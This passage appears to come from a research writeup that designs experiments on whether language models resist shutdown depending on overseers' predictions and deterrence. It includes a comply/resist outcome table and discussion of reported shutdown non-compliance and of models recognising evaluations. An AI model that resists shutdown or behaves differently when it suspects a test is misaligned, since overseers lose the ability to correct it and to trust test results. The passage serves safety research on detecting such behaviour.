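| Access: sensitivity 0 | Resists | Resists |
| Access: sensitivity 0.5 | Resists | Resists |
| Access: sensitivity 1 | Resists | Complies |
| Deterrence: 30% chance of a press against a resister | Complies | Complies |
| Deterrence: 20% chance | Complies | Resists |
| Deterrence: 5% chance | Complies | Resists |

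Researchers could also check this by changing the size of the reward. If wider access were worth 100 instead of 50, the UDT agent's threshold would fall from 0.69 to about 0.34. A model that merely reacted to the word "prediction" wouldn't show this shift. Since some models respond to meaningless scores, researchers should also include runs in which the overseers have a prediction but draw lots to decide access.

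The wording of the model's goal is harder to get right. If researchers ask the model to do as well as possible on average across all the branches, they have nearly told it to be updateless, and they would learn mainly whether it can do the calculation. If they ask it to keep the shelves full in the hospital where it is now, even a UDT agent has no reason to comply for the sake of another branch. If they don't specify which branches count, they would see what the model does by default, but they couldn't tell whether a model that resisted had read the goal narrowly or chosen act by act.

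Instructions about shutdown cause a similar difficulty. Rajamanoharan and Nanda got 100% compliance by making the instructions clear, which would leave no room for the overseers' conduct to make a difference. But if the prompt says that the model is free to refuse, refusing is hardly resistance. The best compromise may be to use one wording, under which the model complies about half the time, in every run and measure only how compliance changes with the overseers' conduct. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 93 runs per setting, compared with the ten that Kundu and colleagues used.

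Models may also suspect that they are in a test. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's original setup, Gemini wondered in 33% of its non-compliant runs whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. After an advance warning, fewer runs were non-compliant, but Gemini wondered this in 89% of them. Such suspicions are a particular problem here because they can make a CDT agent look updateless. Suppose the agent cares about the real stockroom and thinks it may be in the rehearsal that the overseers use for their prediction. If the overseers follow the rehearsal exactly, complying in it gains the real agent 0.7 × 50 = 35 on average, while complying with a real request loses 80. A CDT agent would then comply if it thought the chance of a rehearsal was above about 70%.

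Researchers could tell the model that the overseers made their prediction earlier, from other evidence, and leave out runs in which the model mentions a test. That would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic reports that its recent models often recognise evaluations without mentioning it.
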